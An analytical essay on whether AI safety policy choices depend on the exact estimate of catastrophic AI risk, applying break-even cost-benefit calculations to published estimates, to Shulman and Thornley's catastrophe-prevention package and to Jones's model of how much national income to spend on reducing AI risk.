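# Whether AI safety policy conclusions hold across the range of plausible risk estimates

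## The claim that the exact risk number does not matter, and how to test it

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control over its own future. They disagree widely about the probability of such an outcome, which is nicknamed p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Governments have to decide now, before the disagreement is resolved, whether to fund safety research, require tests before a model's release, slow development down, or forbid some of it.

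The claim that the exact risk number does not matter is right about some AI safety policies and wrong about others. If the same precautions made sense whether the risk was 0.1% or 50%, nobody would need to settle the number, which looks unlikely to happen soon. Fairly simple arithmetic can show which policies depend on it. The arithmetic has to start from a proper risk estimate, meaning a probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, with the exact outcome, the period and any conditions specified.

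### Versions of the claim

The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* makes the broadest version of the claim. It argues that AI is probably the only existential risk (a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse) with a probability above 1% this century. Nuclear war and pandemics seem to pose lower risks. The post concludes that a 1% risk is enough to make AI the top priority, and that finding out where the true number lies between 1% and 99% "doesn’t change priorities much". It also argues that researchers probably need to try as many approaches as they can, quickly, at either end of that range. It challenges readers who disagree to name a project they would leave out if the risk were 1–10% but include if it were 90–99%.

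Another writer estimates a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040, and argues that even people who put the risk at 0.1% should support safety work. World output is around $100 trillion a year, and the writer reasons that humanity's survival must be worth at least ten years of it, or $1 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1 trillion, so someone who thinks the whole risk is 0.1% should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it. But that conclusion holds only if the $1 trillion removes the entire risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the reduction would be worth $100 billion to that person, far less than it cost.

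PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* applies the claim to the widest range of estimates. The list runs from people who are nearly certain of disaster to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it less likely than an asteroid strike. Below the list, PauseAI says that "however high your p(doom) is", you probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future, and asks you to join its campaign to halt the development of the most powerful systems. The 2.76% writer also holds that a wide range of estimates leads to one conclusion, but wants something much milder, with AI innovation continuing alongside the safety measures.

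The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes an argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that does not use any estimate of the total risk. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive, without counting future generations. The argument takes this reduction as given, but how hard it is to achieve depends on the total risk. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, it means removing one five-hundredth of the risk. At 10%, it means removing one-hundredth. For LeCun, who puts the risk at under 0.01%, the reduction is impossible because it is more than ten times the total risk.

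Geoffrey Irving (2026), former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, but claims no precision for the figure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving expects the basic disagreements to outlast any chance of changing course, and wants a pause now. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) sets the number aside for a different reason, which is that it may not help anyone decide. Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They could have got the total right and still missed that laptops and game consoles would supply it. Harford also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added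 that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### What the critics reply

Under the forum post, a commenter who works on setting priorities reported the opposite experience, and would rather have a robust, widely believed estimate than billions of dollars for risk reduction. Estimates set the budgets of competing causes and can also show whether a policy helps or harms. For example, a government considering a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, has to weigh the risk of an accident with its own system against the risk of what a rival might do by getting there first. How much accident risk it accepts, or how long it delays a release for testing, depends on the size of each.

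The post's author answered that 1% is enough to settle the sign, because a risk that high should already make everyone who builds or regulates AI very careful. This does not really address the racing example. A government that put the danger from a rival at 5% and the danger from its own accident at 1% could race and still consider itself very cautious, but it would hold back if the two numbers were swapped.

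The author also wrote that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% does as much good as cutting it from 99% to 90%, since either multiplies the expected value of the future by ten. The two cuts are equally good, but the reason given is wrong. Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% does multiply the chance of survival by ten, from 1% to 10%, but cutting it from 10% to 1% raises that chance only from 90% to 99%. The cuts are equally good because each removes nine percentage points of risk, which saves 720 million lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. Anyone who already knows how many percentage points a policy removes therefore doesn't also need to know the level of risk, but hardly anyone knows the size of the reduction independently of the level.

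Another commenter pointed out that people disagree even about the order of magnitude, including whether the risk is 1% over the next ten years or the next eighty, and whether it is well over 1% or nearer 0.1%. The author accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what does not matter. This is a large concession, because 0.1% and 50% are nearly three orders of magnitude apart.

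Another critic argues that the claim depends on longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in present decisions. If we limit how far ahead we care, this critic says, a 1% risk and a 99% risk call for very different policies, at least when AI's possible benefits are about as large as its possible harms. In the critic's view, at 1% governments should regulate against unlikely disasters, but a broad pause could well do more harm than good. At 99%, a massive halt would be worth it even at the risk of billions of deaths.

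Under longtermism, if extinction would forfeit trillions of future lives, almost any probability multiplied by that loss exceeds almost any present cost, so the claim holds for nearly every policy that lowers the risk at all. Under the person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist, the claim does not hold automatically. This view is therefore the harder test, and the more useful one for a government whose voters are not all longtermists.

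### How far apart the estimates are

Recent figures differ in outcome and period as well as in size:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of AI experts, asked in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. On the assumption of slow AI progress to 2030, the panel's figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* were 0.08%, 1% and 2%; on the assumption of rapid progress they were 1%, 5% and 10%.
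- Four leading AI models, asked in September 2026 about a catastrophe of the same size, gave median forecasts of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.
- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to 241 models. The question sets no deadline. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%.
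- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
- Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke in November 2026 of "something like a coin flip" of AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can. Christiano also gave maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Both figures are in Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*.

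Irving's 50% estimate that everyone dies has no stated time period, and neither do the lowest and highest estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which are from LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

People still cite older surveys, though they are now out of date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in April and May 2023 a group of worried experts put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after they worked through the disagreement together. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*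 describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6% and forecasters put it at 1%.

The outcome attached to an estimate can also change when others repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Many catastrophes on that scale could leave most people alive.

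A single person's estimate is not very firm either. The writer who estimated 2.76% first worked through a chain of claims about AI to reach 30.63%, then multiplied that by three discounts: 0.75 because past prophecies of doom have failed, 0.2 because good forecasters are sceptical, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials do not behave as if they expected disaster. (Such factors should be applied to odds rather than probabilities, which would give about 3.8%.) The factor of 0.2 relies on the 0.12% estimate from the 2023 study, whose organisers had picked those forecasters for their scepticism. Without that factor, the writer's method gives nearly 14%.

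### Whether to act, how much to do, and which way to go

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one: whether to do anything, how much to do, and which of two opposed policies to adopt.

The claim is strongest on the question of whether to do anything at all. Some precautions impose so little burden that almost everyone on the list above should accept them, except perhaps LeCun. But official rules for when to act can include a numerical threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. The expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 is less than a thirtieth of that threshold. Hubinger's "over 10%" within a decade might or might not meet it, because at a constant yearly risk, 10% over five years corresponds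 to 19% over ten. Christiano's 20% within a single year is well above it, if everything Christiano describes counts as catastrophe. A regulator following such a rule would need to know which of these estimates to believe.

How much to do depends far more directly on the risk estimate. The risk reduction from a policy, in percentage points, is the risk estimate times the policy's effectiveness, meaning the share of the existing risk it removes. A policy that removes 1% of the risk takes 0.001 points off a risk of 0.1% and 0.5 points off a risk of 50%, so someone who estimates 50% should value it 500 times as highly as someone who estimates 0.1%. Two people can therefore both support funding safety research but have vastly different budgets in mind. Diminishing returns would narrow the gap, since funders presumably choose the best projects first, but returns would have to fall very steeply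 to close it.

A high risk estimate does not always imply a high value for safety work. Some people are nearly certain of disaster because they think the technical problem is almost hopeless, which would mean that most measures achieve very little. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and thinks a programme would remove 0.1% of it expects the programme to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the programme would remove a tenth of it expects a reduction of 0.2 points, and should value the programme about twice as much. Commenters on the forum post suggested a similar distinction, splitting p(doom) into the chance of surviving if people do nothing and the amount that sustained effort can change.

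The claim is weakest where two policies conflict, such as building a powerful system soon or holding it back. A government cannot hedge by doing some of each, and neither option is clearly the cautious one, because delay would also harm people who are now ill if AI would have brought cures in time for them. The better choice depends on how the danger of going ahead compares with the losses from waiting, so the recommendation may reverse at some probability of harm. A policy can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, for instance if it hands the lead to a more careless developer. In that case, a higher risk estimate weakens the case for the policy.

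### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Finding the point where a recommendation changes requires a common measure for lives and money. Governments regularly decide whether to spend money on small reductions in the risk of death, and they use a measure called the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money per expected death avoided. They infer it from how people trade money against small changes in their own risk of dying, for example from the extra wages that workers want for dangerous jobs.

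Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators use. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and most people in the group would presumably refuse to die for $10 million.

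Extinction kills everyone, so its cost on this measure is the number of people times the value per life. For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, that is $3.4 quadrillion. An American agency weighing American costs might use this count, which deliberately leaves out the rest of the world and everyone not yet born.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the risk estimate, r the effectiveness of a policy, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the policy. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × r. Its expected benefit is that reduction times the loss, and it is worth adopting if the benefit exceeds the cost:

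p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the risk estimate at which benefit and cost are equal, the break-even probability:

p* = C / (r × L)

The policy is worth adopting only if the risk is above p*. A recommendation therefore holds across a range of estimates only if the whole range lies on one side of p*. If p* falls inside the range, people at its two ends should disagree about the policy even when they agree about everything else. A better estimate could be worth obtaining only if it might fall on the other side of p*, because otherwise it cannot change the decision.

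A measure that costs the United States $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.03%, which is $10 billion divided by $34 trillion (1% of $3.4 quadrillion). Nearly every estimate above exceeds that threshold, including the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% in 2023, though LeCun's does not. The claim that the exact number hardly matters is therefore close to true for this measure.

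If the same $10 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even would rise tenfold, to about 0.3%, which is within the disputed range. The sceptics of 2023 should then reject the measure, while Hubinger and Irving should accept it. The only change from the previous case is that the measure is less effective, and people know very little about how effective such measures are.

The same sum for other costs and effectiveness gives the following break-even probabilities, still counting only Americans alive today:

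| Cost | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.3% | 2.9% | 29% |

The bottom right-hand corner meets the forum author's challenge. A trillion-dollar programme that removes a thousandth of the risk should be left out at 1–10% and included at 90–99%. The formula also supplies a step missing from the 2.76% writer's argument, which is how much of the risk the effort must remove. If survival is worth $1 quadrillion, a $1 trillion effort breaks even at a 0.1% risk only if it removes all of the risk. At the writer's own 2.76%, it must remove at least 3.6% of the risk, which may be achievable but would need to be argued for.

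The loss has to match the outcome in the estimate. The expert panel's event kills more than a tenth of humanity, but not necessarily everyone. If it killed exactly a tenth of Americans, L would be $340 trillion, and every figure in the table would be ten times higher. The $10 billion measure would then break even at a risk of about 0.3% if it removed 1% of the risk, and at about 3% if it removed 0.1%. The panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 lies between the two. Estimates that mix extinction with disempowerment are even harder to use, because the value of a statistical life covers deaths but not the loss of human control.

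The risk estimate must also cover the same period as the policy. A rule that lowers the risk only until 2030 should be judged against the panel's 0.3%, not the 5% for the whole century. The panel's estimates depend on how fast AI advances, which matters too. Suppose the $10 billion measure removes 1% of the risk of the panel's event up to 2030. For a catastrophe of that size, the measure breaks even at a risk of about 0.3%, which is above the panel's 0.08% for slow progress and below its 1% for rapid progress. Two officials could apply the same test to the same panel's estimates and disagree only because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

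Some adjustments lower the break-even p(doom). Counting all eight billion people at the same $10 million would multiply the loss by more than twenty, and the $10 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk would break even at around 0.001%. People in poorer countries can pay less for safety, so a figure based on their actual choices would be below $10 million, and the break-even would fall less. A measure may also prevent smaller disasters, which offsets some of its cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If that event did $100 billion of damage, removing 1% of its chance would be worth $620 million and would lower the break-even of a $10 billion measure by about 6%. If a measure cost less or prevented a larger share of these smaller disasters,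 this benefit could cover its entire cost, and the decision would no longer depend on p(doom).

This pricing is sound only for small changes in risk. In the $10 billion example, each American pays about $29, which at break-even buys a one-in-340,000 reduction in the chance of dying. People make trades like this all the time, and governments can reasonably infer a price from them. But someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death will not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, because hardly anyone has $5 million. Similarly, the $3.4 quadrillion is about 34 times the world's yearly output, so Americans could not pay it to survive, and it is useful only as a multiplier for small changes in risk. When a policy would reduce the risk by tens of percentage points, economists have to work instead from how much of their income people could bear to give up.

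## A $400 billion government package against global catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use the value of a statistical life to assess a decade of American spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should spend far more than it does, even if it considers only Americans alive today. They also say that the risk estimates behind this conclusion "need not be perfectly accurate", because it is often enough for the risks to exceed "some low value". Their figures are detailed enough for readers to calculate that value.

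### What the package contains

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17% for the century. If the risk is the same in each decade, it is 1.85% for the next decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

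Spreading the risk evenly over the century is questionable for AI. It turns Ord's 10% into about 1% for the coming decade, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction alone at over 10% in that time.

The measures and their costs over ten years are:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from President Biden's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
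| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Steps against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and work on AI governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemics and only 3% is for AI. The AI money would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on what happens inside them, as well as work on rules and institutions. The $10 billion for AI is an upper limit with no breakdown. At $1 billion a year, it would be at least ten times what they think is now spent on preventing AI catastrophes.

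### From a 0.1-point cut to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. They then put a money value on that reduction:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
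2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of an official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The government pays at the start, but the authors count the benefit only at the end of the decade. They apply a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones, of 7%. Ten years at 7% roughly halves the value, to $646 billion.
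5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion.

Both of the last two figures exceed $400 billion. The package returns about $1.60 per dollar, or $1.30 if only Americans alive today count.

Most of these choices deliberately make the package look worse. The authors round the cost up by a quarter, use the lowest value per life and the highest discount rate that federal guidance offered, and leave out foreigners and smaller disasters. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, and that change alone takes the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the main official value for 2021, $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio goes above 20:

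0.005 × $11.8 million × 330 million × 5/9 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $8.05 trillion

The more generous versions depend heavily on the larger cut in risk. Lowering a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points removes about 5% of it, while lowering it by 0.5 points removes more than a quarter. The higher value per life and the lower discount rate have better support, since both come from official guidance.

Some of that guidance has since changed. The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, twice the figure in the cautious version, which would raise the benefit from $646 billion to about $1.3 trillion. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the Biden administration replaced the discount rates of 7% and 3% with a single rate of 2%. The White House budget office withdrew the 2% guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the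 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, so the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley chose out of caution is official policy again.

### How small the cut could be

The break-even figures below are derived from Shulman and Thornley's costs and benefits, but Shulman and Thornley do not calculate them. If a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $646 billion, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. If only Americans alive today count, the break-even cut is nearly 0.08 points.

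To justify its cost, the package would have to lower the total risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI by 0.06 percentage points. If that risk is 1.85%, this means removing about 3% of it, which may well be achievable. But if the risk were only 0.1%, the package would have to remove about 60% of it, and below 0.06% even complete success would not cover the cost. On the cautious assumptions, the case for the whole package therefore no longer holds at 0.1%.

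The pandemic measures have a separate justification, though. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley reason that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, a yearly chance of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent about a fifth of them. One pandemic in a century is little evidence for estimating that chance, but there is no historical record of AI catastrophes to use for a similar estimate.

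Most of the package could therefore be worth funding even if AI posed no danger. The AI part needs its own justification, especially because it is so small that the package could be worth its cost even if the AI part were not. Ord made a similar point in 2023, in the discussion under the forum draft of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He argued that a package with an average return only slightly above its cost can include parts that return less than they cost, and that a government should drop those parts. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis would have to consider the parts separately, but thought that each would probably pass a cost-benefit test under less cautious assumptions.

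At $10 billion, the AI part breaks even at a cut of about 0.0015 points, or 0.0019 points for Americans alive today. How hard that is depends on the size of the AI risk:

| Risk of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share the AI part must remove | Counting only Americans alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.019% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.004% |

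If the risk is 1%, spending a billion dollars a year on research is worthwhile if it removes at least about one part in 650 of that risk. This is a very modest requirement for a field with so little funding, and at a risk of 10% or 50% the required reduction is close to zero. At 0.1% the research must remove one part in 65, and it is less clear that it would. Someone who accepts the 0.1% estimate should support the spending if they expect the research to remove 2% of the risk, but not if they expect it to remove 1%.

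The requirement is harder to meet if the risk is below 0.1% per decade. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Spread evenly, that is under 0.02% per decade, and the programme would have to remove about a tenth of that risk. These forecasters might think smaller catastrophes are more likely, but they could still reasonably reject the programme.

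These thresholds are higher than in the simpler example of a $10 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk. That measure broke even at a risk of about 0.03%, but on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions it breaks even at about 0.15%. They value a life at $7 million instead of $10 million, allow for survivors, and discount the benefit by ten years. These assumptions raise the threshold fivefold, though none of them concerns how dangerous AI is. Using the current official value of $14.2 million per life would halve the threshold.

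Officials may also want benefits to exceed costs by a comfortable margin. One commenter with experience in the British government thought a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 would not persuade a government to act, and suggested 3 as a reasonable bar. To meet that bar, the AI part of the package would have to eliminate nearly 5% of the risk if the risk is 0.1%, but still less than 0.5% of it if the risk is 1%.

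Ord also pointed out that the cost-benefit case is weaker outside the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people and, by Ord's rough figure, values a statistical life at about £2 million. If Britain paid for the $10 billion AI programme alone, the programme would have to reduce the risk by about 0.02 percentage points to justify its cost, which is a fifth of the total if the risk is 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost, since they would all share the benefit. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they benefit everyone who signs.

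### Why the authors leave out future generations

Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on longtermism because they think its best-known argument, that the loss of all future lives would be overwhelmingly bad, would justify too much. A government that accepted it would have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction.

A government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave and would train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Strict limits on new technology might also deprive people of cures. Shulman and Thornley call this policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also think forcing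 it on voters would be wrong.

They would fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds. For example, if Americans would each give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should publicly commit not to push the government beyond what people will pay. Otherwise, the authors fear, voters will suspect that longtermists plan to sacrifice them, and will shut longtermists out of politics altogether.

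Shulman and Thornley believe that future generations would lose little from this restraint, because the most effective measures already pass the test and further measures partly duplicate them. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second, so either measure alone would remove half a percentage point. Once a government has adopted one, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

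Ord objected that concern for humanity's survival need not be extreme, or even depend on people who do not exist yet. Someone might feel bound to the 10,000 generations who came before and not want to belong to the generation that breaks the chain. Ord would call that person a longtermist too, but recognised that others might not. Even someone who thinks all people matter equally, whenever they live, can accept limits on what a government may force on its citizens. Similarly, people who believe in equality across races and countries do not usually conclude that they must give up everything for strangers. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes raising the world's spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, and in the longer run perhaps to 1% of world output.

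The authors replied that they meant only the best-known argument, and agreed that other longtermist arguments avoid its extreme conclusion. They worry that a government cannot use those other arguments to decide how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. This is a good reply. Ord's budget is moderate, but the idea of an unbroken chain of generations does not explain why it should be 1% of output instead of 0.2%, which is roughly the share of American output that $400 billion over a decade would use. The economist Charles Jones's model offers one way to set such a share. A cost-benefit test does give a limit, but only if the government can estimate how much its spending achieves.

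Ord also disliked the suggestion that going beyond voters' present wishes is undemocratic. He argued that citizens elect leaders partly for their judgement, and admire some for acting ahead of public opinion, as in ending slavery. Thornley answered that advocacy for future people is legitimate, but that there is something wrong with policies that cost far more than the present generation would willingly pay. Their disagreement is probably narrower than it looks, since Ord does not want governments to impose wildly unpopular policies either.

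Shulman and Thornley think their approach is politically feasible because American agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. That practice has become less secure. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency is ending its longstanding practice of assigning a dollar value to better health when it sets air pollution limits. An agency that did the same for catastrophes would have no dollar benefits to compare with the $400 billion cost. Congress, which decides on spending packages, also does not have to follow the rules that agencies apply to regulations.

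### One world in a thousand

The least certain number in the calculation is the 0.1-point cut, which comes from Shulman and Thornley's judgement, not measurement. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ wherever we are uncertain. If there is a 55% chance that the next American president will be a Democrat, a Democrat wins in 55% of these worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call "a low bar".

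This thought experiment helps readers grasp the number but gives them no new evidence for it. A reader who doubts that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points has equal reason to doubt that it rescues one world in 1,000. The package breaks even at about one world in 1,600, and imagining worlds can't show whether the true figure is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Ord warned that cost-benefit analysts usually frown on such speculative estimates when a large funding decision depends on them.

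Thornley replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but the estimate may be biased. People who propose a programme usually believe in it more than others do, and the programmes that reach a government tend to be those with the most favourable estimates. Shulman and Thornley partly guard against this by using 0.1 points when they believe the figure is 0.5.

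Some people would object to the package even if they accepted the number. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points means that in 999 cases out of 1,000, the government spends $400 billion without changing whether a global catastrophe happens, because either none was coming or it comes anyway. This objection applies even if the risk is high. If the package cuts the risk from 50% to 49.9%, it still has only one chance in 1,000 of preventing a catastrophe. Spending the same money on safer roads would almost certainly save someone.

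But people often pay for small chances of making a difference. Most smoke alarms and bicycle helmets never save anyone, and their owners do not regret buying them. The package would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years and lower their risk of death by about one in 1,800, a much larger reduction than the roughly one in 10,000 from which agencies often derive the value of a statistical life.

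The comparison with smoke alarms is imperfect because fires mostly happen separately, so a country that installs millions of alarms can be confident of saving many lives. The benefits of the catastrophe package come all together or not at all. Someone who mainly wants their money to have an effect would therefore choose the alarms, while someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes would lean towards the package, because it helps exactly when billions of people would otherwise die. The second attitude seems better suited to a government, since its citizens presumably care more about surviving than about whether a particular budget had an effect.

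A rule against acting on small chances would also exclude large reductions in risk that are made up of many small ones. If the risk is 50%, a hundred programmes that each remove 0.1 percentage points could together lower it by as much as ten points, provided they do not overlap. A government that rejected each programme for making too little difference would forgo the whole reduction.

Small chances cause a more serious problem when nobody can tell whether a programme helps or harms. The AI part of the package is worth its $10 billion if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000, or 1 in 52,000 if only Americans alive today count. But safety research could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 12,500 chance of causing one. The net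 reduction in risk is 1 in 50,000, just enough to justify the spending. If the chance of causing one is 1 in 11,000 instead, the net reduction falls to 1 in 110,000 and the programme is no longer worth its cost. Nobody can estimate the harm precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a funder would do better to choose research that clearly does little to speed up AI development.

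## Spending a share of national income on reducing AI risk

Shulman and Thornley's calculation tests whether a fixed package is worth its cost, so it cannot show how much a government should spend in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income (GDP) the United States should spend each year for about a decade to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. His answer is 15.8%, or about $4.9 trillion a year, if the risk is 1%, and nothing if the risk is 0.1%.

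The main version of the calculation gives no weight to future generations and assumes that AI will be built. Jones (2024) studies the separate question of whether to build it at all, as does *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

### How the model sets the amount

People in the model divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for one period, normally ten years. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or they live out their lives. Spending more on reducing the risk makes survival more likely but leaves people with less to live on in the meantime. They should keep spending until the enjoyment they give up now with the last dollar equals the value of the expected future life it gains them.

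Jones writes the solution as a product of three factors:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person ($56,000). Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and 180 gives 1.8%, so even cautious guesses seem to justify spending almost 2% of GDP.

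The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. Let p be the risk if nobody spends anything, m the share of it that money could ever remove, and x the share of the decade's income that goes on reducing it:

remaining risk = p × (1 − m + m × e^(−kx))

The number k sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable part. A year's GDP would therefore cut a 1% risk to 0.75%. Since one year is a tenth of the decade, e^(−0.1k) must equal one half, which makes k about 6.93. Each further year's GDP would halve the remaining removable risk.

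With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. The advice to spend heavily holds in all three cases, but the amount nearly triples from the lowest risk to the highest.

Changing other assumptions matters about as much. At a 1% risk, halving the value of a life to $5 million lowers the amount to spend to 8.3% of GDP, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the amount falls to 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the amount also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

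### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports these large numbers with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. An earlier study by Hall, Jones and Klenow found that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

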